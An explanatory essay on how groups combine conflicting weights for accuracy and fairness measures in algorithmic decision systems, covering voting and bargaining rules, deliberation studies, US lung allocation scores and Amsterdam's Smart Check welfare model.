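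The median stops this kind of exaggeration, but in a divided population it gives the majority everything, even when everyone is honest. Feffer and colleagues also consider using the weights of one person picked at random. This gives nobody a reason to lie, and a 30% minority gets its way 30% of the time on average. But the result depends heavily on chance, so a county that chose its risk tool this way could end up with the weights of the resident with the most unusual views.

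### Three or more measures

Medians become awkward when there are more than two measures. Suppose the board adds a third measure and its members report these weights.

| | Measure 1 | Measure 2 | Measure 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Sam | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Tess | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Median | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The medians add up to 0.9, but dividing each by 0.9 gives weights of one third without changing how any two models compare. If each member put all her weight on a different measure, though, every median would be 0, and rescaling could not fix that. The board would then be indifferent between any two models, even if one were better on all three measures.

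The protection against lying also weakens. Feffer and colleagues cite a proof that no one gains by misreporting when the group takes the median of each weight separately. That result holds for people who want each weight to be as close as possible to their own, but board members are likely to care more about which model wins. Suppose model X leads model Y by 0.10 on each of the first two measures and trails by 0.25 on the third. Y wins with the honest medians. Ruth prefers X, so she reports weights of 0.4, 0.6 and 0. This raises the median for the second measure to 0.6, leaves the others at 0.3, and makes X the winner.

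Voting on the models has a different problem because the results can form a cycle. If three models each excel on one measure and score zero on the others, Ruth and Tess prefer the first model to the second, Ruth and Sam prefer the second to the third, and Sam and Tess prefer the third to the first. Gordienko and colleagues found this kind of cycle with AI benchmarks, rather than people, as the voters.

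### Who weights the people?

Harsanyi wrote his theorem about people, and it applies to the board directly. If the board maximises expected utility and is indifferent whenever all its members are, its overall value must be a weighted sum of theirs. When the members share the same utility functions, the board's weight on each measure is then a weighted average of the members' weights. For accuracy, it is

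0.9r + 0.6s + 0.0t

where r, s and t are the influence of Ruth, Sam and Tess, and add up to 1. The theorem does not determine these three numbers. If they are equal, the result is 0.5 and the board picks B. If Ruth counts twice as much as each of the others, perhaps because she runs the department that will use the model, the result is 0.6 and the board picks A.

The result of giving everyone equal influence depends on how the utilities are scaled, so the method isn't neutral. Suppose the board divides its utility for fairness by five and the members adjust their weights to keep their preferences the same. Ruth's weight on accuracy becomes 0.64, Sam's becomes 0.23 and Tess's stays at 0. The cutoff between the models falls to 0.20. The mean weight is now 0.29, which is above the cutoff, so the board switches to A.

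The choice flips because each member's weights have to add up to one. On the new scale, a difference between the models that matters to Tess produces a smaller number than before, as it does to a lesser extent for Sam and Ruth. Compared with the original calculation, Ruth now has about 3.6 times as much influence as Tess. The median and the majority vote pick A on both scales because they depend only on which side of the cutoff each member is on.

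Kinney avoids part of this difficulty by applying the theorem to measures. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve's argument about risks to real people could undermine his condition D, but he answers that his single-measure agents are imaginary. That answer does not work for Ruth, Sam and Tess. If Ruth and Tess each represent a group of patients, the board is in the same position as Teresa with her two medicines, and may reasonably reject the theorem's condition to avoid leaving either group badly off.

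The objection is weaker when board members are judging what the hospital should do. If Tess loses the argument, she may think the hospital has made a mistake, but she hasn't been harmed as a patient would be. So the theorem is easier to accept for a panel of disinterested advisers than for a negotiation between people who will bear the consequences.

### Bargaining

In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a solution to bargaining problems that does not require comparing one person's utility with another's. A person's gain from an option is its utility to them minus their utility if the group fails to agree. Nash's solution is the option with the highest product of everyone's gains. Multiplying all of Tess's utilities by ten multiplies every product by ten, so the choice stays the same.

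Suppose the hospital will keep its current model if the board can't agree. The current model has utilities of 0.68 for accuracy and 0.60 for fairness. Model A has utilities of 0.79 and 0.62, and model B has utilities of 0.70 and 0.73.

| | Gain from A | Gain from B |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 0.101 | 0.031 |
| Sam | 0.074 | 0.064 |
| Tess | 0.020 | 0.130 |
| Product | 0.00015 | 0.00026 |

B wins because A would give Tess very little. But the result depends on the current model. If its fairness utility were 0.50 instead of 0.60, the products would be 0.0015 for A and 0.0010 for B, so A would win. Replacing such an unfair model with A would be a large improvement for Tess too.

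This reasonably describes how people with different bargaining power reach agreement, but it is a poor way to decide what is fair. The worse the existing system treats people, the more they need a deal and the less they can demand. A defendant facing a biased risk tool is in a weaker bargaining position than a court that is content to keep using it.

### When people disagree about facts too

All these rules assume that a person's weights express values, but the weights also depend on beliefs. Two members of the court's committee gave the gap in false positive rates the same weight for different reasons. One thought that narrowing it by a point would save 50 undeserved days in jail a year. The other thought it would save only ten, but cared five times as much about each day. If the first values a day at 1 and the second at 5, both value a point at 50, and any sensible rule for combining their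 answers will return 50.

Yet they would not both arrive at 50 if they agreed about the effect. If a point saves ten days, their values for it average 30, and if it saves 50 days, they average 150.

The economist and philosopher Philippe Mongin called this kind of agreement spurious unanimity. It can also affect the choice between systems. Suppose one official wants fewer people in jail and is 80% sure that a new tool will reduce the number, while another wants more people in jail and is 80% sure that the tool will increase it. Both vote for the tool. If they had the same beliefs about its effects, they could not both favour it, because they want opposite outcomes. A court has little reason to respect a unanimous preference that exists only because at least one person is badly wrong about what will happen.

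Mongin also proved that when people differ enough in both their probabilities and their values, a group generally can't both respect all their unanimous preferences and maximise expected utility unless it follows one member's views entirely. The result doesn't apply to Harsanyi's theorem, which assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities.

One response is to respect unanimity only when people also agree about the relevant probabilities. The economists Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler showed in 2004 that this leads a group to average its members' beliefs and, separately, add up their utilities. Giving the two committee members equal weight produces averages of 30 days saved per point and a value of 3 per day, so a point is worth 90. But a committee can often do better than averaging its beliefs by finding out how many days a point saves.

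### Letting models of people vote

Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019), in *WeBuildAI*, let stakeholders vote on every decision without first agreeing on a single set of weights. The researchers worked for a year with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity whose dispatchers choose which organisation receives each donation of surplus food from shops and other donors. Volunteers then deliver the food. Sending it somewhere nearby saves them time, but donors are often in wealthier areas, so the neediest organisations may miss out. When the dispatchers chose, 20% of the organisations received 70% of the donations.

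The 23 participants included the charity's staff, donors, volunteers and representatives of recipient organisations. They built the system in several steps:

- **Choosing between recipients.** Each participant chose between 40 to 50 pairs of imaginary recipients, which differed in factors such as travel time, local poverty and how recently they had received food. A program estimated the weights that best explained the choices.
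- **Writing a rule.** Those who continued then gave each factor a score by hand and tested the resulting rule on a few pairs. Thirteen answered another 50 to 100 questions afterwards to update the program's estimates.
- **Picking a model.** Fifteen participants compared their two models and saw where they disagreed. Ten kept the one estimated from their choices, and five kept their handwritten rule.
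- **Voting.** For each donation, every participant's model ranks all the possible recipients. With three recipients, a model gives two points to its favourite, one to its second choice and none to its last. The system adds up the points and shows a dispatcher the top twelve.

The two ways of building a model sometimes gave different priorities for the same person. One staff member emphasised poverty and income in her handwritten rule but travel time in her choices. She decided that her choices better reflected what mattered in practice. Another participant kept his handwritten rule because he thought policy should follow principles, even though it predicted only 76% of his later choices, against 90% for the other model.

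Lee and colleagues let the participants decide how much influence each group should have. All but one thought it should depend on people's roles. On average, they gave 46% of the votes to the charity's staff, 24% to recipient organisations, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors. There were only three staff members, so each had about 15 votes out of 100, compared with three for each recipient representative and fewer than two for each donor. The participants accepted this because the staff knew the whole operation. Even most of the donors ranked themselves last.

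The researchers then ran the system on 1,760 past donations and compared its choices with the dispatchers'.

| | Dispatchers | Voting system |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality between recipients (Gini index, 0 to 100) | 68 | 42 |
| Share of donations going to the half of recipients that received least | About 5% | About 20% |
| Median poverty rate in recipients' areas | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

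The system did better than the dispatchers on both need and distance, so the dispatchers were well short of the trade-off frontier. However, this was a simulation, and Lee and colleagues did not compare the system with one whose weights the staff alone had set. Much of the improvement could have come from applying any consistent rule to hundreds of organisations, which a busy dispatcher can't do from memory. Choosing recipients at random gave an even lower Gini index, 32, but did not favour poorer areas.

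The voting rule is a form of averaging ranks, so adding another recipient can reverse the order of two others. Lee and colleagues think people are unlikely to report strategically, because each person's model votes on many unpredictable donations and the person can't foresee how a false answer would affect those donations. That is plausible for food deliveries but less so for a hospital choosing between two known models, where Tess can work out exactly what to report.

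Participants generally trusted the system more because several groups had shaped it. One volunteer trusted the charity less after learning that its staff gave little weight to poverty and food access, the two factors that mattered most to her. The people who eat the food did not take part because the charity had no contact details for them, so staff at the recipient organisations represented their interests.

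### Recovering group priorities from surveys

A survey can reach far more people. In *A Crowdsourcing Approach to Integrate the Preferences for AI Metrics*, Yokota and Nakao (2022) randomly assigned 739 people in the United States to one of four stakeholder roles. Each person ranked five machine learning models from that role's point of view, based on the models' scores on several measures. Each ranking contains ten pairwise comparisons, and the researchers used the rankings to estimate how much each group cared about each measure.

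The groups' priorities fitted their roles, which suggests that the method can detect differences between groups. But the participants were playing parts, so their answers do not show what real defendants or judges want. Some participants received information about the other three groups, and it made no difference to their priorities. Reading about other people's positions is a weak substitute for talking to them, so this result provides little evidence about the effect of a discussion.

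The same researchers later asked people for their own views. For Yokota and Nakao (2025), in *Towards Multi-Stakeholder Evaluation of ML Models*, 837 people each made 20 choices between two imaginary models that predicted which job applicants would be hired. Each time, participants saw the race, expertise and actual result of ten applicants, along with both models' predictions. The researchers gave each model a value, V, which is a weighted sum of its scores on four measures of accuracy and three of fairness (plus a constant). They assumed that

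Probability of choosing model 1 = e^V₁ ÷ (e^V₁ + e^V₂)

If the two values are equal, the person is equally likely to choose either model. If model 1's value is higher by 1, she chooses it 73% of the time. For each person, a program found the weights that made her 20 choices most likely.

The researchers then sorted the participants into five clusters. The two largest contained 89% of them and showed no particular preference about fairness. One favoured specificity (the share of rejected applicants whom the model correctly predicts will be rejected) over precision (another name for PPV), and the other favoured precision. The remaining 92 people had clearer views on the fairness measures but disagreed with each other. Yokota and Nakao warn that averaging everyone's weights could marginalise such minorities.

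The warning is sound, but the clusters may not reflect real groups of opinion. Specificity and precision both fall when a model wrongly predicts that someone will be hired, so it is hard to tell from 20 choices which of the two a person cares about. Errors in the estimates would tend to push the two weights in opposite directions, which could produce two mirror-image clusters of nearly equal size, and these clusters had 377 and 368 members. The participants were also unusual, since almost 95% said they had experience developing machine learning models.

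Before comparing people, the researchers divided each person's weights by that person's largest weight, ignoring signs. Everyone's strongest preference then counted equally, whether the person had chosen consistently or almost at random. This scaling is another decision about how much influence each person gets, though it can look like a technical detail.

### Building a compromise into the model

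Rahman and colleagues put stakeholders' weights directly into the training of a model. Their program searches for the model that minimises

Average prediction error − λ × (w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + … + w₈R₈)

where R₁ to R₈ are the model's scores on the eight fairness measures, the w's are the stakeholders' weights on them, and λ is the importance of fairness as a whole. Agreeing on the eight weights is therefore not enough, because the stakeholders also have to agree on λ.

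They tested this on four public datasets covering income, re-offending, medical visits and German loans. In the re-offending data, they assigned public safety advocates a measure that compares similar individuals, and civil rights organisations one that compares whole groups. In the medical data, they did the same for healthcare providers and public health officials. They first found the best score each party could get if it set the weights by itself, with accuracy no more than five points below that of a model trained without regard to fairness. Then they tried compromises, and the table shows how far each one fell short of those best scores.

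| Data | Weights (individuals / groups) | Shortfall on the individual measure | Shortfall on the group measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-offending | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| Re-offending | 0.9 / 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| Medical visits | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Medical visits | 0.9 / 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

In both cases, the parties came closest to giving up the same amount when one measure had nine times the weight of the other, not when the weights were equal. They would still have to decide whether losing 0.01 on one measure matters as much as losing 0.01 on the other.

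The re-offending figures may not hold in a real court. Without any fairness terms, Rahman and colleagues' model was right 96.6% of the time, while COMPAS was right about 65% of the time by ProPublica's count. Such a large difference suggests the model's inputs may have included information that revealed the outcome.

The stakeholders in these tests were also imaginary. Rahman and colleagues chose each party's measure based on their reading of the literature, and they describe the pairings as hypothetical. A real civil rights organisation might care about several measures or object to the court using a risk tool at all.

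## What happens when groups and public bodies deliberate over such trade-offs?

The rules for combining weights start from the weights people report. If people talk first, they may change their weights or decide that they don't want the system at all. Researchers have studied such discussions among students, members of the public and citizens' juries. Two public bodies, the US organ transplant network and the city of Amsterdam, have also left detailed records of how they made real decisions of this kind.

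### A lecture and a discussion

In *Demographics and discussion influence views on algorithmic fairness*, Pierson (2017) surveyed 87 students in two computer science classes before and after an hour-long lecture with time for questions and discussion. The students had already read ProPublica's article on COMPAS. Afterwards, 74% said at least one of their opinions had changed slightly, 17% said one had changed significantly and 1% said one had changed totally. The other 8% reported no change.

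The table gives average answers to four of the five questions, where 1 is a firm no and 7 a firm yes.

| Question | Men before | Men after | Women before | Women after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Should a crime-prediction program avoid racial disparities, even if that makes it less accurate? | 4.4 | 4.4 | 5.3 | 5.0 |
| Should programs replace judges in predicting who will re-offend? | 3.6 | 4.6 | 2.8 | 3.9 |
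| Should a program that recommends courses use gender, if this makes it more accurate but means it recommends science to fewer women? | 2.1 | 2.5 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Is COMPAS unfair? | 5.3 | 5.2 | 5.5 | 4.9 |

The answers to the first question come closest to giving a weight, and they hardly changed. Support for using programs at all rose by about a point. Pierson suggests it may be easier to change people's minds about facts, such as whether programs predict better than judges, than about which definition of fairness is best.

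The discussion did not reliably make students' answers more similar. After the class, their answers were more spread out than before on course recommendations and slightly more spread out on COMPAS. The gap between men and women narrowed from 0.9 to 0.6 on the first question but widened from 0.7 to 0.9 on course recommendations.

This is modest evidence about deliberation because there was no comparison class, the students answered again straight after the lecture, and they had mostly listened to one speaker, Pierson, who also ran the survey. For example, after Pierson told them that academics broadly agreed on the need for transparency, they became less willing to let companies keep their algorithms secret.

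In *A Responsive Engagement Approach to Promote the Development of ‘Fairer’ Algorithms*, Webb, Davoust and colleagues asked 106 people to choose between five algorithms for allocating university courses to students, who had rated each course from 1 to 7. Some algorithms maximised the total rating, and others raised the lowest rating any student ended up with. Three of the five also gave some priority to students with good grades. Seventy-two participants answered online, and 34 took part in focus groups, where they wrote down their choices and then discussed them.

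About 77% of the choices were for algorithms that protected the worst-off student, and 17% were for algorithms that maximised the total. People split fairly evenly over whether good grades should earn priority. The focus groups clarified people's reasons without moving them towards a consensus. The stakes made more difference than the focus groups did. Many people gave more priority to students with high grades when the places were in medical specialisms that would shape a student's career than when they were in a minor elective course.

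### Negotiating over fairness measures

In *EARN Fairness*, Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2025) required groups to reach a decision. They asked 18 people with no background in AI how to measure the fairness of a credit-rating model.

Each person first spent an hour one-on-one with a researcher, using an interactive tool that explained eight measures with a plain definition and a chart for each. For measures that compare groups, the tool also showed individual applicants as pictures, sorted into coloured blocks, so that people could see whom the measure counted. They could change a prediction and see how the scores changed. They then ranked their three favourite measures and said how much unfairness they would accept. Eight participants found the tool mentally demanding.

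Three measures received nearly all the first choices:

- Seven people chose conditional statistical parity, which requires the model to give good ratings equally often to each group among people who are alike in some relevant way, such as having the same kind of job.
- Six chose counterfactual fairness, which requires that a person's rating would stay the same if only their age, gender or foreign worker status were different.
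- Five chose consistency, which requires similar ratings for similar applicants.

Two of these participants ranked counterfactual fairness and consistency equally. One person ranked equal opportunity first, another ranked equalized odds first, and nobody ranked demographic parity first. Supporters of conditional statistical parity liked comparing people by their work or savings. One participant objected that a person's job and credit history may depend on age. Several worried that nobody could define "similar" objectively enough for consistency to work.

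Luo and colleagues then formed three teams of six, separating people with similar preferences, and asked each team for a unanimous decision. One person did not attend. The researchers let the teams work out how to decide.

The first team used majority votes to shorten the list, then split three against three between conditional statistical parity and counterfactual fairness. After more discussion, they agreed to apply conditional statistical parity first and use counterfactual fairness as a second check when somebody complained. In the second team, everyone explained their choices but nobody changed their mind, and a vote failed because the team would accept only a unanimous result. They eventually put conditional statistical parity first and added individual measures. Five members wanted counterfactual fairness and the sixth wanted consistency as well, so they included both.

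In the third team's debate, two members did much of the arguing. The side that favoured counterfactual fairness got it ranked first, and the other side got conditional statistical parity ranked second. People in all three teams mostly compromised on the order of the measures and kept their favourite on the list.

Supporters of consistency were the main exception. If each first choice earns three points, each second choice two and each third choice one, conditional statistical parity gets 36 points, consistency 23 and counterfactual fairness 21. Yet all three teams adopted counterfactual fairness, and only one adopted consistency. In the first team, a participant had argued that consistency would be hard to explain because someone would have to say which applicants count as a person's "neighbours". The negotiations therefore led to a different result than adding up the ballots would have,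 at least partly because of an argument made during the discussion.

In reaching these agreements, however, no team had to say how much conditional statistical parity it would give up for counterfactual fairness, or how many more mistakes it would accept to improve either. A bank that wanted to train a model to these specifications would still need weights for the two fairness measures and accuracy.

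### Two citizens' juries

In a citizens' jury, a small cross-section of the public spends several days hearing evidence and discussing a policy question. Van der Veer, Riste and colleagues studied two such juries in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (2021). The juries met in Coventry and Manchester in February and March 2019. Each had 18 members, chosen to resemble the English population in age, gender, ethnicity, education and employment. The jurors met for five days and received £500 each. An independent panel checked the materials for bias.

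The juries weighed accuracy against explainability, meaning how far people can find out why a system made its decision. This is a different pair of values from accuracy and fairness, although some jurors connected them, because they thought that explanations would help people to detect bias. In each of four scenarios, they chose between three imaginary systems:

- System A was less accurate than a human expert but could explain its decisions fully.
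- System B was as accurate as an expert and gave a partial explanation.
- System C was more accurate than an expert and gave no explanation.

| Scenario | Votes for A | Votes for B | Votes for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing a stroke | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching donated kidneys to patients | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Shortlisting job applicants | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Deciding whether to charge someone with a minor offence or offer rehabilitation | 15 | 13 | 8 |

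Many jurors thought that an explanation of a stroke diagnosis would do little for the patient, while a mistake could be fatal. For job applications, they thought feedback could help applicants do better next time, and they doubted that there was always one best candidate. For the minor offence, they thought an explanation could help the offender change and help officials notice biased data. These are mostly claims about what explanations achieve, so evidence could change the jurors' weights without changing their values.

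Support for explanations seemed stronger when jurors were asked only how important they were than when jurors had to choose between explanation and accuracy. In the criminal justice scenario, 26 of the 36 jurors called an explanation fairly or very important, but only 15 chose the system that was fully explained but less accurate.

The Manchester and Coventry juries had the same materials and facilitators, so comparing them gave a rough test of whether deliberation leads different groups to similar conclusions. Their results were similar in three scenarios. On job applications, however, the Manchester jurors split evenly between the three systems, while 14 of the 18 Coventry jurors chose B. An organisation that had commissioned only the Coventry jury would have thought the public much more united than it was.

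The juries show what fairly well-informed people chose, but not how much the discussion changed their choices, because van der Veer and colleagues report no votes on the scenarios taken before jurors heard the evidence. The choice of witnesses may also have influenced the jurors. In the medical scenarios, they heard from a kidney patient and someone who supports stroke patients. In the others, they heard from recruiters and criminal justice experts, but not from a rejected applicant or a defendant. The results informed British guidance on explaining AI decisions, which advises organisations to consider the context.

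### Deciding who gets a lung

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which runs the US system for allocating donated organs, has written explicit weights into its policy. Its lung score is a weighted sum that balances equity against medical benefit and practicality, rather than one statistical fairness measure against another. Unlike Kinney's formula, which ranks prediction systems, the lung score ranks patients.

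Under the old rules, patients at hospitals within 250 nautical miles of the donor came first, so a patient just outside that radius could be passed over for a much less urgent one just inside it. *Establish Continuous Distribution of Lungs* (Miller and Alcorn, 2021), the network's briefing paper on the reform, reports an analysis of the weights these rules implied. For adult donors, closeness to the donor accounted for 81% of a patient's priority, while urgency and expected survival together accounted for only 10%.

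The network then asked the public to compare the factors in pairs and judge their relative importance. The exercise ended in October 2020, and its 196 participants included patients and transplant professionals. Software turned their answers into weights. The network's Lung Transplantation Committee used the results as a starting point, and the network's Board of Directors considered the committee's proposal in December 2021.

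| Factor | Public exercise | Committee's proposal | Since the emergency revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency (expected survival without a transplant) | About 25% | 25% | 23.61% |
| Expected survival after a transplant | About 25% | 25% | 23.61% |
| Being hard to match because of blood type, antibodies or height | Unclear | 15% | 14.17% |
| Being under 18 | 20% | 20% | 18.89% |
| Having donated an organ while alive | About 12% | 5% | 4.72% |
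| Efficiency (distance from the donor) | 10% | 10% | 15% |

Miller and Alcorn's figures for patients who are hard to match are inconsistent. They give the public's weight as roughly 40% at one point, but the other weights they report leave only about 8%.

The committee departed from some of the public's answers. It cut the weight for living donors to 5% because they very rarely need a lung and a higher weight would have taken points from other factors. It kept the 20% for children after a simulation suggested that a higher weight would hardly increase their chance of a transplant. It also tested several balances between urgency, survival and distance.

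| Simulated result | Old rules | Efficiency 10%, urgency and survival equal | Efficiency 20%, urgency and survival equal | Efficiency 10%, urgency counts double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths on the waiting list | 435 | 260 | 280 | 231 |
| Patients who die within two years of a transplant | 23.4% | 23.4% | 24.1% | 23.7% |
| Median distance from donor to patient (nautical miles) | 195 | 353 | 236 | 345 |

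Giving urgency twice the weight of survival after a transplant would have prevented the most deaths on the waiting list. The committee preferred equal weights because they gave the best combined survival before and after transplants, and because most people in the public exercise wanted the two to count equally. Some people later objected that doctors can predict survival after a transplant less reliably than survival without one. The committee considered this objection but kept the weights equal.

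The committee also had to choose the scales, which decide what the weights mean. A patient aged 12 or over gets

Points for survival after a transplant = 25 × (expected days alive in the first five years ÷ 1,826)

The five points for having been a living donor are worth as much as one extra year of expected life, and the 20 points for being under 18 are worth four years. If the committee had given living donors 12 points and kept survival at 25, a past donation would have been worth about 2.4 years. Participants in the public exercise could not have known these exchange rates, because the committee moved from a one-year to a five-year scale only afterwards. It did so partly because some participants had complained that one year was too short.

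The committee chose a curve for urgency that adds points faster as expected survival gets shorter. A patient whose expected survival over the next year falls from 100 days to 30 gains about nine points, while the same 70-day drop from 365 days to 295 adds less than one. The committee reasoned that losing a day matters more to a patient with few days left to receive an offer.

The proposal drew 237 public comments, and about 1% of those who responded opposed it. The comments did not change the weights. The new score took effect in March 2023, and in September 2023 the network adjusted the points for blood type to improve access for patients with type O. *Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation* (2026), a medical review, describes encouraging early results, with more transplants and fewer deaths on the waiting list, and no worse short-term survival after surgery.

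### The emergency revision

Agreeing on the weights did not ensure that people followed the ranking. Organ procurement organisations sometimes skip patients and offer an organ to someone further down the list, for example because they fear it will go to waste. They did so in 19% of all deceased-donor transplants in 2024, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS expands oversight into organ transplant network*. For lungs, the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the federal agency that oversees the network, found a rise in skipping that coincided with the new score.

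OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (2025) explains that the network's board took emergency action on 20 November 2025, raising the weight on efficiency from 10% to 15% and cutting every other weight in proportion. The board hoped that shorter journeys would make the ranking easier to follow. HRSA has since announced that the change is in force, and the network began a new monitoring period on 7 May 2026. The change expires after twelve months unless the board makes it permanent after public comment.

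The board also replaced the scale for distance, which affects some patients more than the new weight does. Under the old formulas, a patient 250 nautical miles from the donor got about 1.5 more points than one 1,000 miles away. The new weight alone would have raised that difference to 2.2 points, but with the new scale it is about 9.2. Most of the increase therefore comes from the scale, which a debate about whether efficiency deserves 10% or 15% would not address. The extra 750 miles used to count as much as three and a half months of expected life after a transplant, and now counts as much as nearly two years.

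Patient groups objected to how the board made the decision. The Lung Transplant Foundation (2026) and others complained in a letter that the lung committee's unanimous recommendations "appear to have been overridden", and argued that skipping was largely no longer a problem for lungs. The network says that the committee reviewed several options and the board approved one of them. Both accounts could be true if the board chose an option that the committee had examined but not recommended. The public comment version of OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* concedes that the change will not completely end the skipping.

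The network had planned to move other organs to the same kind of score, starting with lungs. HRSA's *A Year in Review* reports that the agency told the network to pause related policy development until it had dealt with out-of-sequence allocation. In March 2026, a working group on the problem was starting to plan its response and expected to make recommendations in April, according to an OPTN board summary (2026).

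### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam wanted a model to help decide which welfare applications its staff should investigate for mistakes or fraud. Investigators can demand bank statements and visit applicants' homes. The city hoped that the model, Smart Check, would lead to fewer investigations, find more of the faulty applications and avoid bias. According to the Dutch Algorithm Register, it used 15 pieces of data about each applicant, and an employee checked its results.

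In *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports tested the model using results that the city calculated at the newsroom's request. The first version looked biased against non-Dutch applicants on three measures and against Dutch applicants on a fourth.

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
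| Share of those flagged who were wrongly flagged (false discovery rate, or 1 − PPV) | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Share of the whole group wrongly flagged (false positive share) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of blameless applicants wrongly flagged (false positive rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The city chose to equalise the false positive share because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It rejected the false discovery rate as too focused on the model's efficiency.

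Equalising the false positive share need not equalise the false positive rate, which is calculated only among applicants who did not warrant investigation. In these data, about 47% of Dutch applicants and 60% of non-Dutch applicants warranted investigation. If the model wrongly flagged 15% of each whole group, it would flag about 28% of the Dutch applicants who did not warrant investigation and 37% of the non-Dutch applicants who did not. A non-Dutch applicant who did not warrant investigation could reasonably ask why the city included those who did when it calculated the burden on people like her.

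To reduce the bias, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. Among cases that had warranted investigation, it gave more weight to applicants with Western nationalities and less to those with non-Western ones. Among the other cases, it did the reverse. This weakened the link the model had learned between non-Western nationality and faulty applications. Before the change, applicants with non-Western nationalities were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with Western ones. Afterwards, the two groups were wrongly flagged at almost the same rate.

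Other gaps widened, including the gap in false discovery rates between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants and the gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and other applicants. A model that falls short of the trade-off frontier can sometimes narrow several gaps at once, so Lighthouse Reports goes too far in arguing that reducing one kind of bias always increases another.

The city tried the adjusted model on real applications in the middle of 2023. The bias reappeared in the opposite direction, with the model now wrongly flagging Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. Lighthouse Reports found that the model mostly led to more investigations and was hardly better than the old process at finding applications that deserved one. openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, gives a more favourable account. It says the model seemed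 to outperform the old method, with fewer false positives, but the test for bias was inconclusive. Comparing the two methods was difficult because the model had fully replaced the old process during the pilot, so the city had no current results from caseworkers.

### The council that said no

The city had asked for outside advice well before the pilot. Its Participation Council, a body of up to 15 residents and representatives of interest groups, advised on welfare and employment policy. At the end of 2021 the Smart Check team explained the model, its data and the bias analysis to the council and answered questions. The council then deliberated on its own.

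In March 2022 it advised the city to stop. It considered some variables, such as year of birth, discriminatory. It also thought processing so much personal data to find a small share of irregular applications was disproportionate, and it worried that the city was using algorithms on its residents without enough transparency or democratic control. Only the first objection concerns bias between groups, so no choice of fairness measure could have answered all three.

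The city removed variables that might discriminate, took more care to show that it was using personal data responsibly, and continued the project. Many of those involved believed in it. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, thought promising early results had vindicated the team's approach, according to an investigation on the Pulitzer Center's website.

In November 2023 Hans de Zwart, a researcher whom the team had asked for advice, recommended ending the project. He argued that the model would inevitably risk automating unequal treatment, and that the city had not shown it was useful enough to justify that risk. The same month, the responsible alderman, Rutger Groot Wassink, stopped development because the city could not be certain of preventing unintended discrimination. The city council agreed in April 2024.

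The old process did not meet the demanding standard of certainty either, since caseworkers had wrongly investigated women more often than men. If decision-makers reject a model for any risk of bias but don't hold the human process to the same standard, they will keep the human process even when it is worse. De Zwart's second argument avoids this problem because it compares the risk with the benefit.

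### Changed weights, agreement and refusal

The lung committee cut the public's 12% weight for living donors to 5%, which is the clearest case of deliberation changing a weight. Its members had rough estimates of how each set of weights would affect patients. Pierson's students had no such estimates, and their views on trading accuracy for smaller disparities barely changed. People may revise their weights more readily when they learn about the consequences, but this comparison is only suggestive because the two groups differed in many other ways.

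Agreement came more easily when people wanted the same thing. In the stroke case, where the patient and the hospital both want the right diagnosis, 31 of 36 jurors chose the most accurate system. The jurors divided over the criminal case, where a defendant and the public may want different things. Luo and colleagues' teams avoided some disagreements by adopting several measures at once. The food charity in WeBuildAI similarly avoided having to agree on a single set of weights by counting a vote from each participant's model.

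Whether people reject a system depends partly on whether they have that option. The jurors had to pick one of three automated systems, and the credit-rating teams had to pick a measure. The lung network could not decide against ranking patients, because there are too few lungs for everyone who needs one. Amsterdam's council could reject Smart Check because caseworkers were already screening applications. An organisation that wants to know whether people accept its system, as well as how they would adjust it, should therefore include the existing process among the options and score it on the same measures.

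A weighted sum can represent a refusal of this kind. If privacy is one of the measures, someone may find that even the best version of the model scores below having no model, because its benefits are too small to make up for the intrusion. Amsterdam's Participation Council seems to have reasoned this way about personal data. The council's complaint about democratic control is harder to represent, because it concerns who should make the decision, and a better score on the other measures would not give residents more say.

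## Why should people who disagree accept weights set by deliberation?

Groups that deliberate about weights rarely end up unanimous. This usually leaves some members, and some people outside the group whom the system will be used to judge, subject to weights they think are wrong. Philosophers who study health care rationing have argued that people can have good reason to accept a decision they disagree with if it comes from a fair procedure.

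### Accountability for reasonableness

No health system can pay for every treatment that would help someone. *Accountability for reasonableness* (Daniels, 2000) reports that some countries first set up national commissions to write principles for setting priorities, but the principles were too general and unclear to use. People disagree about how much priority the worst off should get, and about when benefits to different people can be added together.

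The philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin proposed four conditions for a fair procedure and called them "accountability for reasonableness." Wong adapts these conditions to prediction systems.

| Condition | In health care | Wong's version for prediction systems |
|---|---|---|
| Publicity | Decision-makers publish their decisions and reasons | They also explain in plain language what the system does to people, and which groups gain or lose |
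| Relevance | The reasons are ones that fair-minded people accept as relevant | Decision-makers look for the choice that is most acceptable to the people who like it least |
| Revision and appeals | People can challenge decisions, and decision-makers revise them in the light of new evidence or arguments | The same, but more urgently, because the technology is new |
| Enforcement | Someone ensures that decision-makers meet the other three conditions | Regulators hold private companies to them too |

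Wong thinks allocating health care and choosing among fairness measures are alike because decision-makers cannot satisfy every reasonable claim. There isn't enough money to meet every health care need, and it is mathematically impossible for a predictive system to satisfy every fairness measure. Someone still has to decide, often a private company that answers directly only to its shareholders.

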